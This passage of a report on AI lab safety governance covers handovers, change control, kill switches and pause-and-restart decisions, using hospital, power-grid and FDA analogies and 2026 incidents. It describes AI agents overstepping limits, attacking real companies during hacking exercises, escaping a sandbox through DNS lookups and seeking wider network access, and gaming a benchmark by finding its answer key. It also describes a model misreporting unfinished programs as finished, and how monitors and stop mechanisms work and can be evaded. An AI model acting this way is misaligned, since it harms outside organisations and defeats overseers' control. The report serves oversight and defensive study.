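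Handovers between teams are easier to miss because no change of shift prompts them. At OpenAI, the people who rebuilt the package service in July 2026 did not know what responders had recognised in June, perhaps because nobody thought of the work as passing from one group to the other.

### I-PASS, a hospital trial of better handovers

The best-known evidence that a structured handover prevents harm comes from hospitals. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014, Starmer and colleagues studied doctors in training on the children's wards of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The doctors learned to cover five points, whose initials spell I-PASS:

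- *Illness severity*: how sick the patient is.
- *Patient summary*: what has happened so far and what the plan is.
- *Action list*: what the next doctor has to do, and by when.
- *Situation awareness and contingency planning*: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- *Synthesis by receiver*: the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

The hospitals also ran workshops and practice sessions, introduced a standard written document, had senior doctors observe handovers and comment on them, and campaigned to make staff take handovers seriously. Researchers counted errors across 10,740 admissions in the six months before this programme and the six months after it.

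| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | Down 23 per cent |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | Down 30 per cent |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | No significant change |

If the programme caused the whole improvement, it prevented one injury for roughly every 71 admissions (100 ÷ 1.4). Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after the programme, so longer conversations don't explain the improvement.

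The study made a before-and-after comparison, and no hospital kept to the old way for comparison, so changes other than the programme could explain some of the result. American hospitals, for example, had to shorten the longest shifts of first-year doctors in July 2011, while the study was under way, and less tired doctors might make fewer mistakes. People may also take more care when they know researchers are watching their handovers.

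The design dealt with some of these doubts. Each hospital collected both sets of figures in the same months of the year, so winter illnesses should not have distorted the result. The doctors who classified the incidents did not know which period each came from. The third row of the table also helps, because if patients had been healthier in the second period, or the researchers less thorough, unpreventable harm should have fallen too. However, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and nobody can tell which part of the programme mattered most. A developer who copies the five headings onto a form without the training and observation should not expect a 30 per cent improvement.

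The receiver's summary is probably the most valuable part to borrow, since it exposes misunderstandings while the person handing over is still there. Serious AI incidents are too rare for a company to judge a new handover procedure by comparing incident counts before and after. It could instead ask a few receivers each month, an hour after a handover, which safeguards are off, which alerts are open and when the authorisation ends. The share of wrong answers would show fairly quickly whether handovers were working.

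### A cable with two owners

Handover between organisations is harder because neither side can give the other orders. Britain's electricity industry deals with this in the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for companies connected to the transmission network. Its Operating Code 8 (OC8) applies when one company's crew relies on precautions that only another company can take.

Suppose a power station needs to repair equipment at the point where the station connects to the network. Its engineers can open the switches on their own side, but the switch on the other side belongs to the network owner. Each company names a safety co-ordinator for that connection point. The power station's is the *requesting* co-ordinator, and the network owner's is the *implementing* co-ordinator.

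The two co-ordinators agree which equipment to isolate and where to earth it. The implementing co-ordinator has this done, then fills in a form called a Record of Inter-System Safety Precautions (RISSP), which identifies each switch, its location and how staff have secured it. He passes the details to the requesting co-ordinator, who copies them onto a form of her own and reads them back. Both forms then carry the same number. The power station cannot issue a permit to its crew, under its own safety rules, until these steps are complete.

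The network owner must leave the precautions in place until the two co-ordinators have cancelled the record together. If a precaution might have stopped working, the co-ordinator who finds out must tell the other without delay. Before allowing a test that could affect the other company's equipment, such as applying a test voltage, the requesting co-ordinator must confirm that nobody is working on the other side and get the implementing co-ordinator's agreement.

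If a company sends a model to an outside tester and the test runs on the tester's computers, the company, like the power station, relies on a boundary that it cannot inspect or close from its own offices.

### Anthropic, Irregular and the open connection

The company Irregular builds hacking exercises and runs them on new models for AI developers. Anthropic used Irregular's environments for *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve secret information. Anthropic's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet.

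Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on Thursday 23 July 2026, the day it began searching its old transcripts. On Monday 27 July it told Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, but could not at first reach the third. It published its account of the first three incidents on 30 July and disclosed the fourth on 9 September. Irregular built all four exercises, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

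| Model | Why it looked outside the exercise | What it did to real organisations | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target shared a name with a real company's website | Took credentials and user data, and deleted a user account in one run | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Documents in the exercise told staff to install a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that ran it to enter a security company's database | The public library removed the package within an hour |
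| An internal research model | It could not reach its target | Scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the company was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, disclosed in September | It had accidentally cut off its own target | Became administrator of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of tokens |

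Each of these runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching live would have had plenty of time to step in.

The public accounts don't make clear what each company thought it had agreed to. Anthropic blames both a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it made internet access available unintentionally. It also argues that some exercises need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers can use the internet.

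The accounts differ on other points. Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise, the one with the problematic company name, and treats its customers' later disclosures as the same underlying issue. Anthropic, however, describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. Irregular says the instructions for that exercise gave the model the target's name and internal network addresses, while Anthropic says none of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because a prompt can tell a model where its target is without saying that other systems are off limits.

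METR has agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. It may be able to find out what the two companies told each other.

### Which rule would have exposed the mismatch

If the companies held different beliefs about the setup, reading it back would have revealed the difference. Irregular's co-ordinator would have listed the network connections, and Anthropic's would have repeated them and checked them against her prompt. An engineer who thought the exercise needed the internet would have objected as soon as she said the model had no internet access.

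But if both companies believed that the connection was closed, they would have read a false statement to each other and agreed on it, and only a test could have revealed the mistake. With both co-ordinators on a call, someone inside the environment could have tried to load an ordinary outside web page, which takes less than a minute. A page that loads shows that the connection is open, though one that fails to load rules out only the most obvious route. Either explanation fits what the companies have published, so a handover between organisations should include both the exchange of statements and the test.

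Finding the fault afterwards was much harder. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular says such behaviour appeared in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late, after hundreds of steps.

The shared name needed a separate check. Irregular had looked for real companies with that name when it designed the exercise, but missed a little-known website. It now wants to repeat this kind of check before each run. Anyone can register a new web address, so an old confirmation that a name is fictional is weak evidence.

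The fourth incident exposed a different gap, because the model in effect tried to hand over to its supervisors and nobody was there to respond. In January 2026, after Opus 4.6 had made its own task impossible, it tried to end the exercise with a command that should have stopped the run. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software, and the model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. An alert for a failed stop command would have brought an engineer to the run about three months before the earliest of the other incidents. The two organisations should therefore test the stop command together before they start, and agree who responds when a model uses it.

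OC8's rule on failed precautions would also have led to an earlier warning in July. Anthropic saw signs of the open connection on Thursday and told Irregular on Monday. It had stopped its own tests at once, and it may have wanted to be sure of the facts before it contacted anyone. But Irregular has since confirmed that the incident with the shared name involved several of its customers. A brief warning on Thursday that the environment might be open would have let Irregular protect them while Anthropic kept reading transcripts.

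### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

The sandbox checks that Anthropic asks of outside testers are part of a longer list of practices it published on 31 August. The full list applies when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own sandboxes, agents or testing software.

The list also requires the tester to state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed and where the network boundary lies. During the run, a monitor given the same statement must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

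The monitor needs the statement of scope because even legitimate attacks in a hacking test look suspicious. According to Irregular, existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate attacks in its exercises. A monitor given the list of permitted machines can ignore attacks on them and stop attacks on anything else.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that a clear statement of scope can work very well. Researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 incident from points in the transcript, and the model interacted with the real company's system in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a registration record that showed the company to be a genuine business made almost no difference (67 per cent). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading rather than attacking. A direct message prohibiting access cut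 it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, but it lacked a clear statement that the company was off limits. Mythos 5 was harder to stop in its own replays.

A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any action its author forgets stays forbidden. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September, more than two months later, and after this and similar discoveries cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

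The published practices don't name anyone who must accept the environment on Anthropic's behalf. A tester could misconfigure the environment, miss the error in its own check and begin the exercise. Irregular plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions and agree them with its customers, which would partly close this gap. The two companies could close the rest by each naming a co-ordinator and not starting until both co-ordinators have signed the same numbered record.

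### A handover sheet

The sheet below continues the invented example of the model that learned to use a code-execution tool. The training team passes the sheet to the evaluation team, which passes it to the team that runs the model for staff.

| Item | Training to evaluation, 11 June | Evaluation to deployment, 22 June |
|---|---|---|
| What is being handed over | Weights from steps 200, 300 and 400 | Weights from step 300 only, with the files listed in R-31 |
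| Current isolation | Environment 12, under I-31; outside web page tried at 13:50 and blocked | Staff sandbox, under I-32; outside web page tried at 15:30 and blocked |
| Disabled safeguards | Cyber filter off; all monitoring on | None; filter 14 tested from an ordinary staff account |
| Unresolved alerts | At step 240 a program tried to contact an outside address and failed; cause unknown at 14:00 | None; the alert came from a code library that looks for updates |
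| Known failures | Under the old grader, the model printed expected answers without calculating them; it may still do so in subtler ways | The model sometimes reports that a program has finished when it has run out of time |
| Temporary access | Two training engineers can still log in to environment 12; remove by 18:00 | Evaluators can read staff logs until 6 July |
| Expiry dates | T-32 on 14 June; I-31 on 15 June | I-32 on 20 July; R-31 on 31 August |
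| Questions asked | "Did anyone repeat the escape attempts on the step 400 weights?" Yes, for 60 hours, and they found no way out | "May someone who handles customer records use a colleague's account?" No, and the login page now says so |
| Acceptance | S. Iyer refused at 14:10 because of the alert, and accepted at 17:05 once the training team had traced it | M. Adeyemi accepted at 16:50, after the release authorisation at 16:05 |

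The outgoing team should fill in every row of the sheet except the last two, which the receiver completes. The receiver repeats the main points in her own words, then asks her questions. Before she signs, she should check at least the isolation and the safeguards on the live system. An AI model could draft the sheet from the logs, but a person from the outgoing team needs to read it and add anything that seemed odd but didn't trigger an alert.

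The entry for temporary access is easy to neglect because leaving an account open causes no immediate trouble. The training engineers might need to answer questions about environment 12, but they can do that without access to change it. Each temporary account therefore needs a removal time and someone to confirm that it has been removed.

The deployment team should receive both columns and the name of someone on the training team. If each handover passes on 90 per cent of what matters, two in a row pass on only 81 per cent, and the items lost are likely to be the ones the middle team thought unimportant. The evaluators might leave out the printed answers because their own tests found no sign of them. A staff member who notices the model producing correct results unusually fast would then have no reason to suspect cheating.

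## When an authorisation ends: further changes, emergencies, pauses and restarts

An authorisation can end in four ways: the system changes beyond what the holder signed for, the evidence behind the signature expires, an alert suspends the authorisation, or the team finishes the work. A team will nearly always notice that it has finished, but it can miss the other three endings because the model usually keeps running as before.

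Release record R-31 from the invented example, which lets 200 staff use a chatbot that can run programs, could end in several ways. An engineer might replace tool 1.2 with tool 1.3, which the record does not cover. R-31 runs until 31 August, but it depends on isolation record I-32, which expires on 20 July. If nobody renews I-32, the chatbot has to stop six weeks early. A monitor might detect the chatbot trying to contact an outside address. The company might also replace the chatbot with a newer model and close the record.

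After a change or an expiry, the holder can sign a replacement authorisation once she has evidence about the system's current state. When the work is finished, the team closes its temporary accounts, switches any filters back on and cancels the record so that nobody can reuse it. A suspension is harder to handle because it leaves the work half done. Anyone on call should be able to impose one on suspicion, but lifting it should require evidence and the holder's signature.

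OpenAI's monitor for long-running internal sessions can pause a session and alert the user, who can continue the work if the alert was false. This is convenient when most alerts are harmless, but the user wants the task finished and is badly placed to judge whether the model went too far. When an alert concerns a breach of the boundary, someone other than the user should decide whether the session continues.

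### How small changes add up

Suppose the staff chatbot breaks one of its limits in 4 per cent of test tasks. The company requires a new release authorisation for any change that raises this rate by more than a tenth. Over the summer, engineers reword the prompt, add a program library, lengthen a time limit and make nine other edits, and the holder agrees that each is minor. If each edit raises the rate by a twentieth, none of them needs a new authorisation. But together the twelve edits multiply the rate by 1.05¹², or about 1.8, so by September the chatbot breaks one of its limits in about 7.2 per cent of test tasks.

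The engineers would probably not notice this, because each edit moves the true rate by only 0.2 to 0.35 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the measured rate in a test of 1,000 tasks by about 0.6 points. The total rise of 3.2 points is much easier to detect, because it is about three times the typical chance difference between two such tests. The company should therefore compare each new version with the last fully reviewed version, rather than with the version before it.

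Even this comparison would probably not reveal the problem until about the eighth edit. If the company requires a full review after every five edits, however minor they look, it does not have to detect the decline before acting.

Also, permissions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A chatbot that reads customer records may be safe, and so may one that sends email, but a chatbot with both permissions can send the records to a stranger. Eight permissions make 28 pairs, and a ninth adds eight more. A reviewer who looks only at the ninth permission on its own will miss all eight new pairs.

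The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effects. In one ChatGPT outage, an engineer entered a single invalid configuration value, and several services read it and began to crash. OpenAI reversed the change, but some users saw errors for about 55 minutes. The company then promised to split up configuration shared between services. The outage didn't put anyone's safety at stake, but an engineer could loosen a shared safety setting just as easily, and the services would keep running, so there would be no crash for anyone to notice.

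### When the law or a company's rules require reassessment

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*. A change made after the system goes on the market counts if it alters the purpose the system was assessed for, or if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. For example, a company that starts using a recruitment tool to decide whom to dismiss changes the tool's purpose. Moving the tool to a faster server would not normally count.

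This test depends on a change's effects, so a developer cannot avoid it by keeping a harmful edit short. But the developer has to judge those effects before it knows whether it needs the assessment that would reveal them. The Act also gives little guidance on how changes accumulate, so a company that considers each change separately could decide every time that it was not substantial, even if the combined effect was.

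The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a cruder measure for general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Anyone can check this number, but it is a weak test of danger because a developer can use a tiny fraction of that computing power to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

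Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, both specific events and the calendar can prompt a reassessment. For models covered by the EU Act, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its published report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting that risk. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated version or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

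Whether or not any of this happens, OpenAI decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It makes three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update. This leaves out changes in the outside world, such as a newly published way past the model's filter, though that might count as one of the other triggers.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Plans can fail, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra, and the old model then stays in use with an old report.
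- OpenAI considers the model similarly safe to, or safer than, a comparison model under the EU code of practice. If each model needed only to resemble the one before, a series of them could drift a long way, so the comparison should always be with a model that went through the full assessment itself.

The six-month check is useful because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. But the framework does not require OpenAI to suspend a model during the reassessment, so an outdated justification can remain in force until staff finish the new one. Under the three-part scheme, the release authorisation would lapse on its expiry date, and nobody could use the model until the holder signed again.

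### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This suits a metal implant better than a program that its maker improves by retraining it on new scans. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes certain future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make those changes without another application.

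The FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI divides a plan into a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. The protocol has four parts, which the table applies to the staff chatbot.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA looks for | Invented plan for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of changes, specific enough to test | Retrain the cyber filter up to once a month; add program libraries from a list of 40 |
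| Protocol: data | Where new data will come from, and how the maker will keep test data separate | Attack prompts written by staff testers, with a fifth of them reserved for testing |
| Protocol: retraining | What may change and what must stay fixed | Only the filter's weights may change; the chatbot's weights stay fixed |
| Protocol: evaluation | Tests and pass marks, set in advance | The filter blocks at least 985 of 1,000 harmful requests and at most 20 of 1,000 ordinary ones |
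| Protocol: updates | How the maker will install the change, inform users and watch for problems | 20 staff use it for two days, then all 200; filter 14 stays ready to restore |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | A new library could hide data in images that the filter cannot read, so test every library with the latest filter |

If a retrained filter blocks only 970 harmful requests, it has failed and the old one stays in use. To lower the pass mark, the team would need approval for a new plan. The method also lets the holder read one plan carefully instead of twelve approval requests in a hurry.

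Similarly, under the EU Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

The method works best when the changing part has a narrow job that engineers can measure, such as finding tumours on a scan or blocking a request. It is much less suitable for further reinforcement learning on a general-purpose model, where training on programming tasks might also affect how the model handles a password or describes its own work. A plan could still limit the tasks and the number of training steps, but nobody could list every behaviour to test, so the holder should review each such run separately.

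### Emergency changes

Some changes cannot wait for two signatures, for example if, at three in the morning, a chatbot starts telling customers how to make a poison. What the engineer on call may do alone should depend on whether the change tightens or loosens control of the model. She can stop the model, remove a tool, tighten a filter or restore the last approved version. She should not add a permission, open a network path or switch off a monitor, even if that seems the quickest repair. If a repair needs wider access, she can pause the model first, which usually leaves time to wake a colleague. Pausing disrupts service, especially if customers rely on the model for urgent work, so the release record should name a fallback.

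A change meant to make the system safer can still do damage. A hastily tightened filter could block a hospital's questions about poisoning, or stop the security team from investigating the attack that prompted the change. A second engineer should therefore check the change within an hour or so, and the authorisation holder should review it by the next working day. Both need to see what the first engineer changed and why, and which version to restore.

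Emergency access also needs an expiry time. Companies often keep a *break-glass account*, which has unusual powers and alerts other staff whenever someone uses it. The powers can end automatically after an hour. A change made with them is harder to handle, because automatically undoing an unreviewed security fix would reopen the vulnerability. If nobody reviews the fix in time, the system should stay paused.

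Reversing a change is usually the fastest way to repair its unexpected effects. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes how engineers installed faulty code on a cluster used mainly for low-priority work. The cluster was also managing some work for customers, so a model and ChatGPT's search function began to fail. OpenAI rolled the code back, and the problems lasted between 20 and 35 minutes.

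Search Engine Journal reported that, after another ChatGPT outage, OpenAI said it was replacing a uniform approval process for experiments with one based on risk. That is sensible if somebody independent assigns the risk level, because an engineer who wants a change quickly has a reason to call it low-risk.

### The edit to Grok's system prompt

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and one version answers posts on his social network, X. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered that version's system prompt. Grok then began to answer unrelated questions, including one about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, and users noticed the mismatch.

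The next day, xAI said that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It called the edit unauthorised and said that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person or explain how they had done this. A similar thing had happened in February, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said at the time that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

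After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers. The checks address the cause most directly. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, but only if the published file matches the one Grok is using. The monitoring team could shorten the next incident if it had the power to restore an earlier prompt.

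The next serious failure came within two months, on 8 July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. According to xAI, an update to code that ran before the model received a post had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update was live for 16 hours.

Some of the remedies seem to have been in place. xAI had published its prompts, so outsiders could see that it had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it removed this line on 8 July. But by xAI's account, the harmful instructions came from the surrounding code. A rule that protects one prompt file doesn't stop other code from adding text to the prompt. The approval has to cover everything the model receives, and an engineer should check this by recording the full text that reaches the live model.

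The 16 hours are also hard to reconcile with effective round-the-clock monitoring. The monitoring team may not have existed yet or may have lacked the authority to withdraw the update. xAI removed the old code and rebuilt that part of the system, which should prevent the same failure but does not show that a different unreviewed change would be caught sooner.

### The alert of 20 September 2026

For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A responder who is only fairly sure that nothing is wrong therefore still has to pause.

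OpenAI published the rule on 18 August. Just over a month later, a model in training reached the internet, and staff took far longer than 30 minutes to stop it.

The task was to identify a person who had written a blog post, using biographical clues. The agent was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reproduces much of OpenAI's report on what it did:

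1. The search tool returned nothing useful, so the agent wrote code to query other search engines. Those requests failed.
2. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information. It found the test's questions and scoring program in the stored web pages and searched them for the answer.
3. It tried to contact a public chatbot directly, and a proxy blocked the request.
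4. It discovered that the DNS service, which looks up internet addresses, could still reach the public internet. It used a feature of a public domain service to pass questions to a chatbot inside these lookups.
5. Its first attempts brought no usable answer. After it made its program wait 19 seconds instead of 6, it received the reply "The capital of France is Paris".
6. It sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to search the web, fetch websites or open a wider connection.

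Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the agent never identified the person and eventually asked for more information. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. The last four questions are still worrying, because the agent was using a limited connection to look for a better one.

Detection worked well. A person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes of the breach, but the run then continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the alert had the highest priority, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

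OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that when the run continued, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A responder who knows that dangerous runs stop automatically may reasonably assume that a run still in progress is harmless. The alert should therefore show whether the automatic stop has worked. If it has not, the person on call should stop the run before investigating why.

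The incident also invalidated OpenAI's safety case for the run, which had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that the monitor would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach it, though the monitor detected this. OpenAI has since blocked this route at two independent layers, either of which would have been enough, and limited DNS lookups to approved domains and record types.

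OpenAI decided never to resume training that model, although the reward signal had already correctly penalised what it did. In this report's terms, OpenAI cancelled the authorisation for that run and suspended the others. A penalty reduces a behaviour only over many attempts, during which the model can still act. The model may also have learned something from the successful route that OpenAI did not want to keep, though the company has not given this as its reason.

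### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to its model. Raj describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. Each time the job needs output from the model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run. If somebody has stopped the job, the engine rejects the request.

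OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly write and change their own job code. A stop command inside that code might work in one experiment and fail in the next. There are far fewer inference engines, and they work in much the same way.

The monitor that watches frontier training can trigger a stop itself, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. This addresses the failure of 20 September more directly than the speed of the stop does, because shutting down a job in seconds doesn't help if people spend two hours deciding whether to do it.

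After Control Room receives an order, the model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds. This delay occurs because the engines briefly store recent permissions instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. For a single agent, 35 seconds is probably acceptable, but 1,000 agents that each act every ten seconds could take 3,500 more actions in that time.

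The steps before the order take much longer. For frontier reinforcement learning, a reviewing model checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If a problem began just after a check, 30 minutes could pass before the next one, and OpenAI's targets allow another hour for raising and judging an alert. With the 35 seconds added, the total is just over an hour and a half. Automatic stops could remove most of the half hour for judging the alert, but they would interrupt more harmless work.

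If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request until it recovers, an arrangement engineers call *failing closed*. If research could continue during a fault, an agent could escape these controls by crashing the service. The Insider reports that by mid-November, failing closed applied to research on frontier models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also keeps checking for models running outside the system, which Control Room could not stop.

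CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a stopped job's underlying process can keep running, although it gets no more output from the model. The September agent had written a program to send questions to the chatbot. A program like that could continue after the model stopped responding, so staff also need to cut the job's network access and end its programs.

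Control Room resembles part of the scheme proposed here, because a job cannot use a model without a valid permission that others can withdraw. The published descriptions do not explain whether it checks that a job matches its safety case. Without such a check, a researcher could get approval for one set of tools and then add another under the same identifier. If the identifier were tied to the hashes of the approved files, the engine could refuse the altered job.

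CIOL also notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results and has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms. The last two figures would help outsiders judge whether staff are likely to trust Control Room. If nearly every stop were a false alarm, researchers would soon press for higher thresholds.

### Pauses and restarts, July to October 2026

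OpenAI's pauses never stopped all of its research. They covered particular models and kinds of work, and some jobs restarted while others waited.

| What stopped | When | What OpenAI did before restarting | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet | From late July; jobs restarted one by one | Set stronger rules for sandboxes and networks, and assessed each job | Who approved each restart |
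| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Attacked and strengthened the research environment, and widened monitoring | What result would have prolonged the pause |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Ran smaller training jobs to study behaviour and test safeguards | Which findings were enough |
| Astra work that did not meet new security standards | From 7 August | Moved the work to stricter environments, starting with safety and alignment research | When the last job moved |
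| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | September, until 1 October | Closed the DNS gap, attacked the environment again, and improved monitoring and shutdown | Who approved the restart |

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI imposed the stricter rules on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. That evidence was enough, without an accident, to end the permission to run the model in the existing environments.

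The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week, while other models received 17.2 per cent more, which offset about 85 per cent of the reduction. These figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

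OpenAI takes this as evidence of flexibility, and it does suggest that a narrow pause is less disruptive than managers may fear, since the chips can do other work. But a pause that moves computing power to other models reduces risk only if those models are safer or their environments are sound. The holder of a suspended authorisation should ask where the staff and chips are going next.

The evidence for restarting has usually consisted of repairs and tests of those repairs. Before OpenAI restored access to the long-task model that had escaped its limits earlier in 2026, it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Like the replay of the Hugging Face incident, this test provided weak evidence about faults nobody had yet seen. The summer's security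 work had the same limitation. OpenAI had attacked and strengthened its research environment before training resumed in August, but the DNS gap was still there on 20 September.

After that incident, OpenAI set two conditions for restarting. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming. The second condition didn't require any particular result, so a team could meet it whatever the attacks found. They found a great deal, including routes to the internet, even though the agents had already lost direct access. Exame reports that OpenAI's researchers had helped the agents with code and hints, which made the test harder than an ordinary training run.

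One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its maintainers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw. For about eight months, the repair existed but did not protect people who relied on released versions. A restart check has to examine the software that is running, because someone who checked only the record of the repair could have concluded that the flaw was fixed.

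OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying this was 11 days after the pause began. That would put the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the incident, although OpenAI had also said it stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause later. The public learned of the restart on 23 October. It is unclear whether the agents attacked the repaired system again before 1 October, or how much of Control Room was working by then.

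Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed that the environment was ready. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified this. An outside assessor could have checked those patches with modest effort, and it would have been useful to require this before the restart.

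OpenAI has not publicly named the person who authorised it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist may have signed, as the company's September guidelines recommend. In November OpenAI wrote that its board's safety committee may oversee such decisions, but that does not establish whether the committee saw this one beforehand. A short public notice could have settled the matter by naming the approver, the evidence and the objections, while omitting any details that would help an attacker.

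Part of the September restriction is still in force, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It will keep doing so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what those safeguards would look like, according to Engadget. Researchers who want the connection back and those who oppose it therefore have no agreed test for settling the question. Setting that test would be easier now, while no decision about a particular model depends on it.
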